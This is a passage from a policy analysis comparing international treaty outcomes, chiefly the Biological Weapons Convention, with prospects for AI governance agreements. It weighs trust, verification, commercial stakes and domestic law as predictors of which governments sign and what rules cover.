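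The studies measured outcomes ranging from trade flows to child labour, so the researchers converted the results to a common statistical scale. Trade and finance treaties consistently had their intended effects. Treaties on the environment, human rights, humanitarian crises, maritime issues and security showed no measurable benefit, and some were associated with harm. For example, child labour increased after the Convention on the Rights of the Child.

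In *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*, Poirier and Hoffman found that enforcement, such as financial penalties or expulsion, was the only design feature associated with better results outside trade and finance. Complaint procedures, oversight and transparency did not help. Treaties negotiated in larger forums also tended to have weaker effects, and they suggest that consensus talks may weaken a text as negotiators accommodate more countries. The study's protocol, *International law's effects on health and its social determinants*, had planned comparisons by enforcement and by the number of countries involved, so these analyses were not purely an afterthought.

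These findings look bad for the BWC, which has almost every state as a party and relies heavily on transparency, but they do not prove that it has failed. Researchers can hardly compare 189 parties with eight outsiders, and they cannot count the rare attacks a treaty prevents. Trade treaties may look better partly because countries record their trade every year. The team's scale also depends on how precise each estimate was, so a large score need not mean a large change in the world. Most importantly, governments chose which treaties to join, and combining 82 studies does not remove that problem from any of them.

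The synthesis did find that treaties appeared to have larger effects when researchers measured them from signing rather than from ratification or entry into force. Poirier and Hoffman suggest that negotiation itself may change behaviour by exposing officials to new norms. If so, the AI summits could matter even though their texts are weak. But von Stein's data suggest another explanation, since countries already changing their policies may sign at about the time the change becomes visible.

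### An earlier comparison with AI

Wasil and colleagues drew lessons for AI from the BWC and four other security arrangements. They described each arrangement, including one or more cases of non-compliance, and looked for common themes. They concluded that verification is essential, that consensus can cause gridlock, and that technical benefits encourage states to participate.

That method can suggest ideas but cannot test them. All five arrangements had compliance problems, including those with inspectors. Defectors exposed the Soviet biological programme, and nobody could routinely inspect biological sites. The International Atomic Energy Agency could inspect nuclear sites, but it was Iranian opposition figures who exposed Iran's secret nuclear work in 2002. The difference was that nuclear inspectors then went to Iran and found violations. The case for verification is therefore stronger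 for confirming suspicions than for discovering cheating.

The comparison also gives two reasons for the American rejection of the BWC protocol in 2001 that lead to different advice about AI. The reason in the case study is that a cheater could still hide work at undeclared sites, which suggests that an AI agreement would need more intrusive checks. The reason in the lessons is the risk to companies' secrets, which suggests less intrusive checks. American officials raised both objections, so an AI negotiator would probably face both.

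### Rival predictors

If treaty consensus is a poor guide, forecasters need a better one, but trust between governments is not enough by itself. The United States and the Soviet Union deeply distrusted each other when they signed the START I nuclear treaty in 1991, yet they agreed to short-notice inspections and a permanent presence of foreign inspectors at certain sites.

Trust and the ability to check compliance can partly substitute for each other. Australia Group participants cannot inspect one another but broadly share the same aims, while START I's parties relied on inspections. In most of their disputes, BWC parties have neither trust nor a way to check compliance. But inspections also need a working relationship, and in 2023 Russia suspended its participation in New START, a successor to START I, because of Western support for Ukraine.

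The United States and China have little trust in each other on AI. They could probably check each other's large data centres, but there is no accepted test of whether a model would help someone make a virus. Any early agreement between them is therefore more likely to concern computation, or something each would do anyway, than a biological capability threshold.

Commercial stakes explain much of the dispute over open weights, but they do not predict every signature. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft signed the Paris Call and Google and Meta did not, although all five have invested heavily in AI models. Commercial interests can also change, since a company that already pays for careful testing may come to want a law that makes its competitors pay too.

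Domestic law is probably the best guide to which governments will accept an international rule. The Article VIII data suggest that countries often change their own policies first and make international promises later. A government that already requires testing at home would give up little by signing a treaty that requires it. But this predictor is close to the outcome, so it doesn't explain why some countries passed such laws. Domestic law can also change with an election. The United States signed the Seoul statement in May 2024 and, under a new president, refused to sign the Paris summit statement nine months later.

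Domestic law seems most useful for predicting who will sign an agreement, and the ability to check compliance seems most useful for predicting what a serious rule will cover. The computation thresholds in EU and Californian law fit this pattern.

### What thirteen cases cannot show

Each of these four predictors can be present or absent, which makes 16 possible combinations. The table of disputes and successes has only 13 lines, so it cannot cover them all. Eight of the lines involve the BWC, and many involve the same governments, so one policy change in Washington or Moscow can affect several lines. The predictors were also chosen with knowledge of these cases, so a good fit is not an independent test.

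We also cannot tell from these cases what would have happened without the BWC. The treaty may have helped make biological weapons an obvious concern for AI policy, which would be a contribution even if it did not help states agree on safeguards. Bletchley, the EU's code and the Paris Call all name biological misuse or biotechnology. But all three also include cyberattacks, which no comparable treaty bans, so governments may simply have listed the harms that worried them most.

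Some outcomes are also still pending, such as WHO's annex on sharing pathogens and the BWC Working Group's report. The Australia Group's biological lists came long after the BWC took effect, and the Bletchley Declaration is only three years old.
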